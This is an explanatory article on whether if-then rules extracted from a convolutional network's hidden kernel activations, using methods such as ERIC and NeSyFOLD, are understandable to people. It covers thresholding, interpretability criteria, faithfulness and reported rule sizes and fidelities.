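# Are Rules Built from a Convolutional Network's Hidden Activations Understandable to People?

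## What a rule over hidden activations says

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. Researchers have worked on them since the 1990s because a neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, and people can't tell from the weights why a given input led to a given output. A doctor or an engineer could inspect and dispute a list of rules that reproduced the network's outputs.

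Rules about images are hard to write because a photograph reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, with no named properties for the conditions to refer to. One solution, which has become more common since about 2020, is to take the conditions from inside the network, giving rules such as "if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not, the image shows a bathroom". Whether anybody can understand such a rule depends on what "kernel 54 is active" means.

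### From an image to a class

A convolutional neural network is a classifier built from layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector, called a kernel or filter, is a small block of learned weights, perhaps five pixels by five, that slides across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative result with zero. The result is large where the patch of image fits the pattern and small or zero elsewhere. The results from all positions form the kernel's feature map for that image. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and Garcez, 2020) uses a small network for 28-by-28 pictures of clothing as its worked example. Each feature map in the network's first layer holds 784 numbers, one for each five-by-five patch.

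Kernels in the second layer slide over the first layer's feature maps instead of the image, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. VGG16, a standard network that much of the work on rules over kernels starts from, has thirteen of these convolutional layers. The last one has 512 kernels, each of which outputs a 14 by 14 map of numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A final group of layers combines all those numbers into one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

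Training adjusts all the weights together until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs, and nobody chooses which pattern each kernel responds to. Researchers found in the mid-2010s that kernels in the later layers still often come to respond to objects or parts of objects. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, treat this finding as the basis for the whole line of research. There would be little point in writing rules about kernels that responded to nothing people recognise.

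Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the network into a function g, which maps the image to the feature maps, and a function h, which maps the feature maps to the class. Rules over the last layer's kernels replace h but leave g unchanged. Since g does nearly all of the pattern detection, the rules explain only the last step of a long computation.

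### From a feature map to a condition

A logical rule is made of conditions that are either true or false. Such a condition, or its negation, is called a literal. It is a hidden literal if its truth depends on the output of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the final scores). Turning a feature map into a hidden literal reduces many numbers, 196 in VGG16, to a single true or false value. The two best-known systems both do this in two steps.

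The first step replaces the map with its norm, a single number for the overall strength of the response. *ERIC* (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions; Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in the map. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. The choice matters a little because, when two maps have the same L1 norm, the L2 norm is larger for a strong response in one place than for a weak one spread across the image. For example, suppose one map contains a single 4 and three zeros, and another contains four 1s. Both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L2 norms are 4 and 2. Neither norm records where in the image the response occurred.

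The second step is quantisation, which compares the norm with a threshold. Write *a* for a kernel's norm on one image. Then the kernel counts as active, and its literal as true, under these conditions:

- **ERIC:** *a* > mean of the kernel's norms over all training images
- **NeSyFOLD:** *a* > α × mean + γ × standard deviation of those norms, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7

Researchers choose the values 0.6 and 0.7 instead of having the network learn them. Padalkar and colleagues kept the same values in their 2025 work.

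An invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose the training set has only five images, and one kernel has these norms on them:

| Image | Norm | ERIC's formula (threshold 6) | NeSyFOLD's formula (threshold about 6.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | false | false |
| 2 | 3 | false | false |
| 3 | 4 | false | false |
| 4 | 6.5 | true | false |
| 5 | 14.5 | true | true |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 4.51, so the NeSyFOLD threshold is 0.6 × 6 + 0.7 × 4.51, or about 6.75. On image 4 the kernel is "active" by one convention and "inactive" by the other, although the network and the image are the same. The example uses the same norms in both formulas to isolate the effect of the threshold, but the real systems would also start from different norms.

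If image 5 is replaced with one whose norm is 4.5, the mean drops to 4 and the NeSyFOLD threshold to about 3.46. Image 4 now makes the literal true under both formulas, although its own feature map hasn't changed. NeSyFOLD's formula is now the more lenient one, making the literal true for three images, compared with two under ERIC's. In general, it is stricter than the mean only for kernels whose standard deviation exceeds about 57% of their mean. "Active" therefore means that the kernel responded strongly relative to this particular training set, as judged by the chosen formula.

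Quantisation also discards how strongly a kernel activates. ERIC's formula treats the values 6.5 and 14.5 in the original table as the same. Padalkar and colleagues blame this step for most of the accuracy that networks lose when rules replace their final layers, because training tuned the kernels to pass graded values to those layers rather than binary ones.

Instead of the norm, Odense and Garcez use the value at a single position in the feature map. They pick the position whose value, split at the best point, is most informative about the network's output. One of their literals is true when neuron 96 of the first hidden layer has a value of at least 0.0004. A literal in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a rule extractor for deep networks, is true when node 0 of hidden layer 2 has a value of at most −0.37244028. Every hidden literal is true when an internal value lies on one side of a cut-off.

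### From conditions to rules

After quantisation, each training image is a row of trues and falses with one column per kernel, and an ordinary rule-learning algorithm can learn rules from these rows. ERIC grows a decision tree that predicts the network's own output from the row, and each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. NeSyFOLD uses an algorithm called FOLD-SE-M, which learns default rules with exceptions. In an example from Padalkar and colleagues, a raw rule assigns an image to class 2 if kernel 3 is not active, kernel 54 is active and exception "ab1", defined by another rule, does not apply. Once the kernels have labels, the same rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it has no bed, has a bathtub and is not exceptional.

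NeSyFOLD's rules form an ordered list, and the first one that fits an image decides its class, so a reader has to interpret each rule in light of the ones before it. In the 2023 preprint of *NeSyFOLD*, a rule set for telling bathrooms from bedrooms contains the line "not bed3, therefore bathroom". This line makes more sense as a fallback for images that fit none of the three earlier rules than as a definition of a bathroom. The next line has the same condition but the opposite conclusion, "not bed3, therefore bedroom", so as printed it can never take effect.

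### One rule, three readings

The first rule that Townsend and colleagues print from their experiment on road scenes is short:

LW ∧ ¬SG → street

The rule is that LW and not SG implies street. It was extracted from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to sort photographs into desert roads, forest roads and streets. A person could take this rule to mean at least three things.

The letter pairs in the rule stand for two of the 512 kernels, LW for kernel 334 and SG for kernel 500. They are serial numbers, written as pairs because the alphabet is too short for so many kernels. Someone with a list of which kernels are active on a photograph could apply the rule without a mistake and have no idea what it was about. Ngan and colleagues, whose rules for sorting faces contain literals such as QE, DD and LC, call such codes "only meaningless symbol assignments" until pictures accompany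 them.

Stated in terms of thresholds, the rule is that if the L1 norm of kernel 334's feature map on this image is above that kernel's average over the training images, and the norm of kernel 500's map is at or below its own average, then the network's output is usually "street". The conditions are precise by construction, and anyone with the network can check them. But they describe quantities inside a computer, and the conclusion is about the network's output, which may not match what the photograph shows.

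Townsend and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that a scene with a crowd and no grass is a street. They chose the words "crowd" and "grass" by looking at the ten training images that activate each kernel most strongly. They point out that no human would reason this way in general, since crowds also gather away from streets and some empty streets have grass. But the only alternatives here are desert roads and forest roads, so people without grass are good enough evidence of a street.

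Translating a rule's thresholds into a scene means guessing what raises each kernel's norm, and detail is lost in the process. According to the fuller description, the images that activate kernel 500 most strongly show desert with patches of grass, which is abbreviated to "grass". With the desert restored, the rule becomes "a crowd, and nothing much like grassy desert, therefore street", which sounds much less odd than the published wording. The negation can also mislead, because "not SG" is true whenever kernel 500's response is average or lower, which can happen even when there is grass in the picture.

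Another rule in the same experiment translates as "no tree trunks, no treetops, no miscellaneous trees, but grass, therefore desert". It misclassified a photograph of a forest road as desert. The photograph contained trees, but Townsend and colleagues suggest that there were too few to activate the tree kernels. If so, the translation "no trees" was false of that image even though the rule's threshold statements were all true.

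Authors still commonly present rules like these as statements about what is in the scene. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD's output as human-understandable rules, reasoning that kernels "naturally function as detectors of local visual concepts". *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), another extraction method, treats a condition as true when an activation is at or above a threshold. It then takes "true" to mean that a feature of the class is present, while acknowledging that the conditions sometimes hold for images of other classes.

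A rule over a table with named columns has none of these problems. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a method for compiling compact networks for small devices, extracts rules from a network trained on Adult, a standard table of census records for predicting income. The rules' conditions refer to the table's original columns. An invented example is "age over 45 and more than 13 years of schooling, therefore high income". Anyone who reads "age over 45" knows what the condition is called, when it is true and what it is about.

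Rules over pixels are hard to understand for a different reason. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) describes a system that learns logical rules directly instead of extracting them from a neural network. Its literals are the pixels of a small image patch, each reduced to on or off, the patch's coordinates, and the negations of all of these. Everyone can understand "this pixel is on" and check it by eye. But a single pixel typically has no meaning of its own, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) observes, and a long conjunction of these literals needn't describe anything a person would recognise. A condition on a hidden activation can stand for something as rich as a crowd of people, but nobody can tell from the condition itself whether it does.

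### How researchers score such rules

Papers on rule extraction report several standard measures, including accuracy and fidelity. *Accuracy* is the share of images that the rules classify correctly. *Fidelity* is the share on which the rules give the same class as the original network, whether or not that class is correct. For example, the crowd-and-grass rule misclassified a photograph of a forest as a street because it showed people and no grass, and the network made the same error. That photograph lowers accuracy but raises fidelity. Fidelity is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know how the network behaves, since rules with low fidelity describe a different classifier.

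*Rule-set size* is the total number of literals in the conditions of all the rules. The crowd-and-grass rule contributes two. The bathroom-and-bedroom list in the NeSyFOLD preprint has nine lines and a size of 14. A reference to an exception counts as one literal, and the exception's own conditions also count. The road-scene rule set has 25 rules and a size of 127. Townsend and colleagues use size as their measure of interpretability because they reasonably assume that a longer program takes longer to read and understand.

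Extraction methods also differ in how much of the network their rules cover. *Layer-by-layer extraction*, also called decompositional, produces rules for separate parts of a network. The simplest version uses only the last convolutional layer. A more ambitious version also extracts rules whose conclusions are hidden literals, as *xDNN(ASP)* does with its "intermediate rules" linking the nodes of one layer to those of the next. Chained together, such rules could in principle explain LW in terms of kernels one layer down, those kernels in terms of the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Odense and Garcez warn that the chain quickly becomes too complex for a person to understand unless every rule in it is extremely simple.

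Accuracy, fidelity and size don't depend on what the literals are called, so replacing "crowd" with LW throughout a rule changes none of these scores. The names matter a great deal to a reader, though. Someone who has only the codes can apply the rule perfectly to a list of active kernels without learning anything about streets. If readers are given only the words "crowd" and "grass", they will look at the photograph instead and sometimes classify it differently from the rule. Understanding the rule could mean being able to follow the codes, knowing what the thresholds measure, or grasping what the kernels respond to in the scene.

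## Arguments about what understandability requires

Researchers have complained for decades that nobody has defined what makes a model understandable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) traces the complaint to 1994, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". Most proposals nevertheless require one or more of four things: a small number of short rules, conditions that mean something to a person, example images that show what each condition responds to, and readers who can use the rules correctly.

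### Few and short rules

Simplicity is the easiest requirement to measure. In their 1995 survey of the field, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle used counts to judge how comprehensible extracted rules are. Townsend and colleagues cite the survey for this practice and count literals themselves, though they call explainability subjective and see no consensus on how to quantify it. Odense and Garcez also find comprehensibility partly subjective and measure complexity instead, by counting the literals a rule needs when it is written out as plain if-then rules.

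The number of literals in a set of rules depends heavily on notation. An M-of-N rule, a form that Towell and Shavlik used for rule extraction in 1993, holds when at least M of its N conditions hold. For example, "2 of {X₁, X₂, not X₃}" stands for three ordinary rules with two conditions each, or six literals in total. In general, the number of literals is M × C(N, M), where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M things from N. One rule that Odense and Garcez extracted for neuron 96 of their clothing network requires at least five of thirteen conditions on pixels. Written as ordinary rules, it becomes 1,287 rules with 6,435 literals in total, yet anyone can apply the M-of-N version by checking thirteen conditions and counting how many hold.

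Size also doesn't measure how much work it takes to apply a rule. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a decision tree can be very large even though each prediction follows one short path through it. He suggests distinguishing a model's total size from the computation needed for a single prediction. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a similar idea from the AI researcher Donald Michie, the "human window", which holds that people can understand a program only if it strikes the right balance between storage and computation.

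Rules over kernels take little storage but a great deal of computation to apply. The crowd-and-grass rule, LW ∧ ¬SG → street, has only two literals. But to work out from a photograph whether LW is true, a person would have to do the arithmetic of thirteen convolutional layers, all of which rule-set size counts as one literal.

Simplicity is a doubtful standard even for rules with ordinary conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the shortest model, which always predicts the most common class, is very easy to interpret but rarely convincing. In their study, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about rules from four domains. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. This is limited evidence about understanding, because the study measured how plausible people found the rules, and none of the rules used hidden activations.

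A set of rules can be too long to understand. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) observes that nobody could work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, even simple ones. Lipton writes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Conditions that mean something

In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), Ryszard Michalski, who helped found the study of machine learning, proposed a comprehensibility postulate for programs that learn from examples. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, he considered it crucial and held that learned descriptions should "bear similarity to human knowledge representations". A condition such as "the norm of kernel 334 is above its average" fails that standard because it does not resemble anything an expert might have written.

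Lipton's version of the requirement, which he calls decomposability, is that every input, parameter and calculation in a model must have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He concludes that some models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs don't qualify. A rule over kernels takes kernels as its inputs, and a kernel identified only as LW is anonymous.

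Early researchers on rule extraction could take names for hidden units from existing rules. Towell and Shavlik converted rules that people had written into a network, trained it on data and then extracted revised rules. They kept the original names for the hidden units that came from the written rules, assuming that training does not much change what a unit represents. If that assumption is wrong, the extracted rule contains a familiar word that no longer describes the unit. The kernels of a convolutional network trained from scratch start as random numbers, so somebody has to find names for them after training.

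Meaningful conditions don't guarantee a sensible rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Everybody can understand and apply it, but it doesn't fit what people know about weather. They call the ability to grasp and apply a model syntactic interpretability, and they call its agreement with existing knowledge epistemic interpretability. The crowd-and-grass rule is a milder case. Its translation is clear but would be a poor guide to streets in general.

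Readers need to know what a rule's terms mean to notice this kind of problem. Lipton recounts the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the risk low. Anyone who knows what asthma is can see that "asthma, therefore lower risk" needs investigating, but they would have no reason to question the rule if the condition were called F17.

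The asthma case is also evidence against a claim by Fürnkranz and colleagues that a model has little practical value to users if it conflicts with what they already know. The claim may be true for someone who wants a weather forecast, but a rule that conflicts with what users know may be the most valuable one in the list when they are inspecting a network for faults.

### Example images

When kernels have no names, researchers usually supply example images, like the ten on which each of ERIC's labels is based. Lipton classes visualisations and explanations by example as post-hoc interpretation, which can convey useful information but often doesn't reveal precisely how a model works. A rule with pictures attached is therefore only partly transparent, because readers can inspect all of its logic but have to guess what its conditions mean.

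If the rules cover several layers, each layer needs its own pictures. If one rule defines LW in terms of three kernels in the layer below, a reader has to know what those three kernels respond to, and then what the kernels below them respond to. Townsend and colleagues cite earlier work which found that kernels tend to have less recognisable meaning in the lower layers, so pictures probably help less there. Ten photographs may all activate a kernel because they share a certain texture, but they will have many other similarities, and the reader can't tell from the photographs which one matters.

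### Readers who can use the rules

Lipton also proposes a standard for the model as a whole, which he calls simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. A rule over kernels meets this standard if the input is a list of active kernels, since a person can apply the crowd-and-grass rule to that list in seconds, but not if the input is the photograph's pixels, because nobody could work through all the calculations from pixels to prediction in a reasonable time.

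*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that tested how well people understood mathematical formulas. It measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaved when one variable changed. The review article *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable. If simulating a model only means getting the right output, rules over kernels are a counterexample, because a person can apply them correctly without knowing what any of the codes mean.

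Michie set a more demanding standard in 1988. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises his three criteria for machine learning and a measure of comprehensibility that Muggleton and colleagues developed from them in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data. Muggleton and colleagues measure comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a definition, without looking back at it.

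Codes such as LW satisfy the strong criterion, which requires only symbols. The ultra-strong criterion needs some adjustment for photographs. People can already recognise bathrooms and streets, so rules about beds and bathtubs are unlikely to make them any better at it. It makes more sense to test whether the rules help people predict the network's output, including its mistakes. Someone who knows the crowd-and-grass rule might guess that the network will classify a picture of hikers in a forest as a street, while someone who has seen only the training photographs probably wouldn't.

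Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that researchers can evaluate interpretability at three levels: with experts doing the real task, with people doing a simplified task, or without people, by measuring a stand-in such as model size. They consider stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Counting the literals in a rule is one such stand-in. Even if experiments showed that people find shorter rules about age and income easier to understand, the result might not apply to rules about kernels.

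### Four cases

Each of the four requirements can hold when the other three fail. The readers in the table are invented, but Townsend and colleagues did extract the 36-rule set, which has 197 literals, from a network's last convolutional layer.

| Case | Few and short | Meaningful conditions | Example images | Reader can use the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd-and-grass rule in codes, for a reader who has only photographs | Yes | No | No | No |
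| 10,000 rules about age, income and schooling, for a reader working in their head | No | Yes | No | No |
| The 36-rule set with ten pictures per kernel, for a reader who sees nothing in common between them | No | No | Yes | No |
| The 36-rule set in codes, for a patient clerk with a list of active kernels | No | No | No | Yes |

People can use rules to predict outputs without knowing what the rules' conditions mean, but they need that knowledge to spot bad reasoning. The clerk can predict the rules' output for every photograph on his list, and he can find any slip in applying them by checking his work. But he can't tell whether a rule is absurd, because that takes some idea of what its conditions are about.

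### From the conditions to the rule

The main argument against calling these rules understandable has four steps:

1. A rule is no clearer than the conditions in it.
2. A reader can come to understand a hidden literal in two ways. One is to unfold it, which means replacing it with conditions on the layer below, and so on until only pixels remain. The other is to learn what it stands for.
3. Unfolding brings back the complexity that the rules were supposed to remove.
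4. So the reader has to learn what every hidden literal stands for, and the shortness of the rules does nothing to help with that.

Lipton's decomposability supports the first step, and Odense and Garcez's warning about chains of rules supports the third. The complexity returns quickly when definitions are chained. Suppose, for illustration, that every kernel in VGG16 were defined by just three conditions on the kernels one layer down. Replacing the two literals in the crowd-and-grass rule with their definitions would give six conditions on the twelfth layer. Repeating this down to the first layer would give 2 × 3¹² conditions, or just over a million, and these would still be conditions on kernels, not pixels.

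One could keep the definitions separate, as in a dictionary. VGG16 has 4,224 kernels in its convolutional layers, so the dictionary would need at most 4,224 entries, which is far better than a million conditions. But to look up LW, a reader would have to go through entries for other unnamed patterns, ending with entries about pixels. The definitions would also be approximate, and Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, warns that errors in one layer of rules pass up to the next and compound.

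Odense also supports the third step with a more general point. For most significant practical applications, he writes, one can represent a neural network as a symbolic system to any desired accuracy, but the resulting system may be no more interpretable than the network. So writing the network as rules doesn't help the reader unless the rules are also simpler. He proposes stopping the unfolding near the top, so that rules describe only the higher layers and other methods, such as pictures, explain the inputs to those layers. He thus accepts the argument, and his proposal relies on readers learning what the literals stand for.

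The first step is too strong as a claim about every kind of understanding, because a person can learn something from the codes alone. For example, the rules for deserts, forests and streets use only 33 of the 512 kernels in the last layer and still match most of the network's answers. An engineer can learn from this which kernels to examine, but it doesn't explain why the network classified a photograph as a street.

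### Learning a term from examples

The most natural reply is that people learn many ordinary words from examples. They learn "crowd" by seeing crowds, hearing others use the word and being corrected when they misuse it, and nobody could define it in terms of pixels. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the forms of transparency he describes. If people had to define a term by raw inputs before they could understand it, they wouldn't understand their own vocabulary. So learning what a literal stands for from examples is not an inferior way to understand it, and people might in principle learn what LW stands for from a set of pictures, as they learned "crowd" from years of seeing crowds.

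However, the pictures that people usually get are much poorer teaching material. ERIC counts a kernel as active whenever its norm is above average, which could be true of a large share of the training images, but the ten exemplars come from the top of the range. This is like learning the word "tall" from ten basketball players and then having to apply it to everyone above average height. The exemplars also include no examples of weak responses from kernel 500, which a reader needs to see to judge whether "not SG" is true of a photograph.

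Some kernels may have no single meaning. ERIC assumes that each kernel corresponds to one concept, but Townsend and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the relationship may be many-to-many. A polysemantic kernel, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, might be active for both dogs and window frames. People can learn that a kernel means "dog or window frame", but only if the examples include both, and the ten images that activate it most strongly might all show dogs.

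People could still come to understand hidden literals from examples, though they may need more than ten pictures. Anyone with the network can check whether a kernel is active on as many new photographs as they like. A reader could therefore look at images on both sides of the threshold, guess which side each is on, and get immediate feedback, which is closer to how people learn words.

### Concepts without words

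Townsend and colleagues couldn't find a clear theme in the images that kernel 269 responded to, which were mostly forest scenes. The closest thing to a common feature was an object in the centre, which was a car in two images, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They provisionally labelled the kernel "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might detect a regularity that people don't readily notice. They argue that automatic labelling wouldn't solve this, because the labels come from a finite list that people wrote. Rule extraction may therefore produce symbols that are important for telling classes apart but that people don't yet have words for.

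This is possible, since scientists coin words for patterns that nobody had noticed. But a kernel with several unrelated meanings, or with none that a person could learn, would also be expected to produce a set of pictures with nothing obvious in common. An experiment could help separate these possibilities. If kernel 269 responds to a regularity that people can learn, those who study enough examples should become able to predict which new photographs activate it, even if they can't explain how. If they never can, replacing the kernel's number with a new word would not help them.

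The stopgap label can mislead readers until it is replaced. The condition "no miscellaneous trees" in the desert rule sounds like part of a thorough check for trees, but if kernel 269 responds to objects in the centre of the picture, the condition has nothing to do with trees.

Townsend and colleagues also answer the objection that no person would infer a street from people and a lack of grass. They write that explaining how a machine "thinks" does not necessarily mean that it thinks like a human. This is a good answer to anyone who, like Michalski, wants rules that resemble an expert's own, because a rule that made the network look more human would have been a worse description of it. However, the reply only defends strange inferences from familiar conditions. Readers can follow the street rule because they know what people and grass are, but they don't know what kernel 269 represents.

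In medicine, some of the same researchers, including Townsend, take a stricter view. In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) apply ERIC to networks that read X-rays. They argue that relying on uninterpretable kernels "is contrary to medical best practice" and that trust erodes if critical decisions depend on them. Their system lets clinicians remove from the rules any kernels that have no clinical meaning.

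The two positions can be reconciled by considering who uses the rules. The ERIC paper distinguishes medical decisions, which a doctor has to justify to other people, from automated tasks where safety is not at stake and accuracy can come first. A researcher may well want to investigate a kernel that nobody can name, but a doctor can't cite it to a patient as grounds for a diagnosis.

Still, the appeal to best practice is not decisive. Doctors use general anaesthetics although nobody fully understands how they work, because extensive evidence shows when they are safe and effective. Similar evidence could in principle justify keeping an unnamed kernel. Removing the kernel could also discard a real sign of disease that radiologists don't know about yet. The case for removal is strongest when nobody can say what a kernel detects, there is no evidence that it is reliable, and the system works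 as well without it.

### Faithful rules and checkable rules

A rule can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the network. This can happen even when fidelity is high, because fidelity only measures how often the rules and the network give the same answers. Odense warns that rules can reach the same conclusions as a model without using the same reasoning, which would matter in a legal case, for example. Rules are faithful in this stronger sense if they use the conditions that the network relies on.

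Suppose that kernels P and Q are active on exactly the same training photographs, but the network's final layers give weight only to P. On those photographs, the rule "Q, therefore street" has the same fidelity to the network's answers as "P, therefore street", but it is wrong about the reason for them. Nobody would find out until a photograph activated one kernel without the other. If Q had the more convincing label, readers might even prefer the rule based on Q.

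ERIC's rules are open to this problem because its decision tree does not use the weights that connect the kernels to the network's outputs. The method also extracts rules for only some of the network's layers, and Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the rest as black boxes. By contrast, a complete list of the network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no person could understand it.

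A computer can check rules formally without knowing what any symbol means. Odense notes that in symbolic AI, a symbol's relationships to other symbols matter more than its meaning. ERIC, for example, automatically merges "A and B, therefore C" with "A and not B, therefore C" to give "A, therefore C". A program could also find the line in NeSyFOLD's bathroom list that can never take effect, or prove that no combination of active kernels satisfies both a desert rule and a street rule.

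The literals need meanings when the property to check is about the world. For example, proving that the rules never classify a scene with a pedestrian as a desert would require a literal that is true whenever the picture contains a pedestrian. LW is unsuitable because it is true only when kernel 334 responds more strongly than average, and one person at the roadside may not produce that response. Even with a suitable literal, the proof would cover only the rules. The network can disagree with them, so it could still classify such a scene as a desert.

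## Measurements of rule size and fidelity at the last convolutional layer

Most published measurements cover rules built from the last convolutional layer. ERIC and NeSyFOLD both learn them from a table of active and inactive kernels, but produce different kinds of rules.

### Trees and exceptions

ERIC's decision tree splits the training images repeatedly, each time by whether one particular kernel is active. Townsend and colleagues choose each kernel using the Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is and equals one minus the sum of the squared class shares. If the network classifies 50 of 100 photographs as streets, the index is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting on LW might give 40 photographs with the kernel active, including 36 streets, and 60 with it inactive, including 14 streets. These groups have indexes of 0.18 and 0.36, with a size-weighted average of 0.29, so the split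 has separated the classes fairly well. The tree stops growing at a preset depth, or when a branch holds less than 1% of the images in the branch above it.

NeSyFOLD learns default rules, of which the standard example is that birds fly unless they are penguins. Its algorithm, FOLD-SE-M, looks for literals that are true of many images in a class and few outside it. If the resulting rule still covers some images from other classes, the algorithm learns a second rule that picks out those images and attaches it to the first as an exception. Exceptions are named ab1, ab2 and so on, with "ab" short for "abnormal", and can have exceptions of their own.

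The list for bathrooms and bedrooms in the preprint by Padalkar and colleagues has one exception. Its first four rules, in words, are:

1. If bed4 is active and mirror1 is not, the image is a bedroom.
2. If countertop1 is active, it is a bathroom.
3. If bed7 is active and ab1 does not apply, it is a bedroom.
4. If bed3 is not active, it is a bathroom.

The exception ab1 applies if bathtub1 is active and neither bed1 nor bed5 is. The numbers distinguish kernels that share a label. If a photograph activates only mirror1, bed7 and bathtub1, rule 1 fails because mirror1 is active, and rule 2 fails because countertop1 is not. Rule 3 would classify the image as a bedroom because bed7 is active, but ab1 blocks it, so rule 4 classifies the image as a bathroom. If bed1 had also been active, ab1 would not have applied, and rule 3 would have classified the image as a bedroom. The exception roughly means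 that one bed kernel isn't enough evidence of a bedroom when the bathtub kernel is also active.

Nested exceptions are harder to follow. In the preprint's list for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the top rule concludes "kitchen" if a kernel labelled "cabinet1_wall1" is active and neither ab4 nor ab5 applies. But ab4 depends on ab3, which depends on ab2, which depends on ab1. Working through all four definitions shows that ab4 does *not* apply in two situations:

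- cabinet4 is active; or
- cabinet9_wall13 is active and, in addition, either bed3 is inactive, or bed7 is inactive and cabinet2 is active.

A reader who skips a rule's exceptions can badly misunderstand the rule. A setting called the ratio limits how many images from other classes the main part of a rule, without its exceptions, may cover for each image it gets right. Padalkar and colleagues set the ratio to 0.8 for desert roads, forest roads and streets, but to 10 for a task with ten kinds of room. In the ten-room task, the main part of a rule could therefore be wrong ten times as often as it is right, and the exceptions would have to correct it.

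### ERIC on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of road scene from Places, a large public collection: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. They trained a separate VGG16 network from scratch on each of the ten possible combinations of three scene types. They then extracted rules from each of the last six convolutional layers, with tree depths from one to five. The results below use the last layer and a depth of five, which gave the best accuracy on validation images.

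| Classes | Network's test accuracy | Rules' test accuracy | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 36 | 197 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

The rule set for desert roads, forest roads and streets is the most accurate and the smallest of the ten. It has 33 distinct literals, which recur across its 25 rules. The set for driveways, forest roads and streets is the least accurate, at 21.3 percentage points below its network. The set for driveways, highways and streets is the largest. Across all ten combinations, the rules are on average about 9.5 points less accurate than the network.

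Apart from the best case, every set has between 167 and 197 literals, while accuracy ranges from 69.6% to 81.6%. The size of one of these sets therefore doesn't indicate how much accuracy it loses. The least accurate set is slightly smaller than the one that loses only 0.1 points.

Even that loss of 0.1 points doesn't prove that the rules behave like the network, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Townsend and colleagues plot average fidelity but don't give it for each combination of classes. The accuracies limit what it could be, because when the rules and the network disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the network is wrong on 18.5% of test images and the rules on 18.6%. They could therefore disagree on between 0.1% and 37.1% of the images, which puts fidelity between 62.9%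 and 99.9%.

The true figure is probably well below the top of that range. The network is 95.0% accurate on the training images and the rules are 85.0% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 10% of these images, even though ERIC learned the rules from them. Their accuracies are nearly equal on the test set because the network loses much more accuracy than the rules on new photographs.

Deeper trees improve accuracy and fidelity, but they make the rules longer and more numerous. At a depth of five, a rule can have up to six conditions, and each further level can double the number of paths through a tree. Townsend and colleagues tried no depth greater than five, so deeper trees might match the network better and produce even larger rule sets. The choice of layer has little effect on the size of a rule set, but chaining rules across several layers makes it grow exponentially. Accuracy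 generally rises towards the last layer, with a peak at the tenth. The researchers suspect that the tenth and thirteenth layers are easier to quantise because each is followed by pooling, which shrinks the feature maps.

### Smaller rule sets

For desert roads, forest roads and streets, Padalkar and colleagues report an average size of 26 over five runs of NeSyFOLD, compared with ERIC's 127. NeSyFOLD's rules are 92% accurate and have a fidelity of 0.94. When the researchers retrained the network with Elite BackProp before running NeSyFOLD, the average size fell to 7, accuracy to 91% and fidelity to 0.92.

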